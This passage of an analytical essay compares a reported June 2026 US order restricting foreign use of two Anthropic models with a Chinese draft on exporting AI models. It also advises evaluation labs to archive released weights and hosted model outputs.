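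Open releases will probably continue at close to their current pace for the next several months. The likely exceptions are the models that worry governments most, such as one that can break into well-defended networks, and testers would particularly want the weights of those. A laboratory that depends on downloads should therefore copy the weights of important models as soon as they come out. It should also save the hosted model's answers in case the weights are never released.

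### The American order of June 2026

The United States briefly restricted foreign use of American AI models, whereas China's draft would allow foreign use of Chinese AI services. The June 22 issue of *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, lists a US Commerce Department ban on the use of two AI models by foreign parties. Two weeks later, the bulletin listed the withdrawal of an export control order on Anthropic's core models, evidently the order that had imposed the ban.

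Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so foreigners could use the models only as hosted services. By banning foreign use, the department in effect treated API access as a release of controlled technology, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft would let a tester in London query a restricted model but might stop them from downloading it, whereas the American order barred the same tester from querying the two models without special permission.

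The two approaches reflect different fears. Restricting the API as well as the weights makes sense if a government worries mainly about what foreigners could do with a model, such as breaking into computers, but it can leave the API open if it worries mainly about losing the technology. China has both worries, but the draft deals mostly with the loss of technology. It is unclear whether the American order, which came in June, influenced the draft, because 玉渊谭天 says only that work on the draft began in the first half of the year.

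China could still move towards the American approach. Announcement No. 48 lets the commerce ministry require registration for other kinds of export simply by issuing a notice, and the summer talks reportedly included the option of keeping the best models in China. The American order lasted only weeks. If China imposed a similar one, a foreign laboratory halfway through its 10,000 requests to Qwen4-Max would have no downloaded copy to finish the test with.
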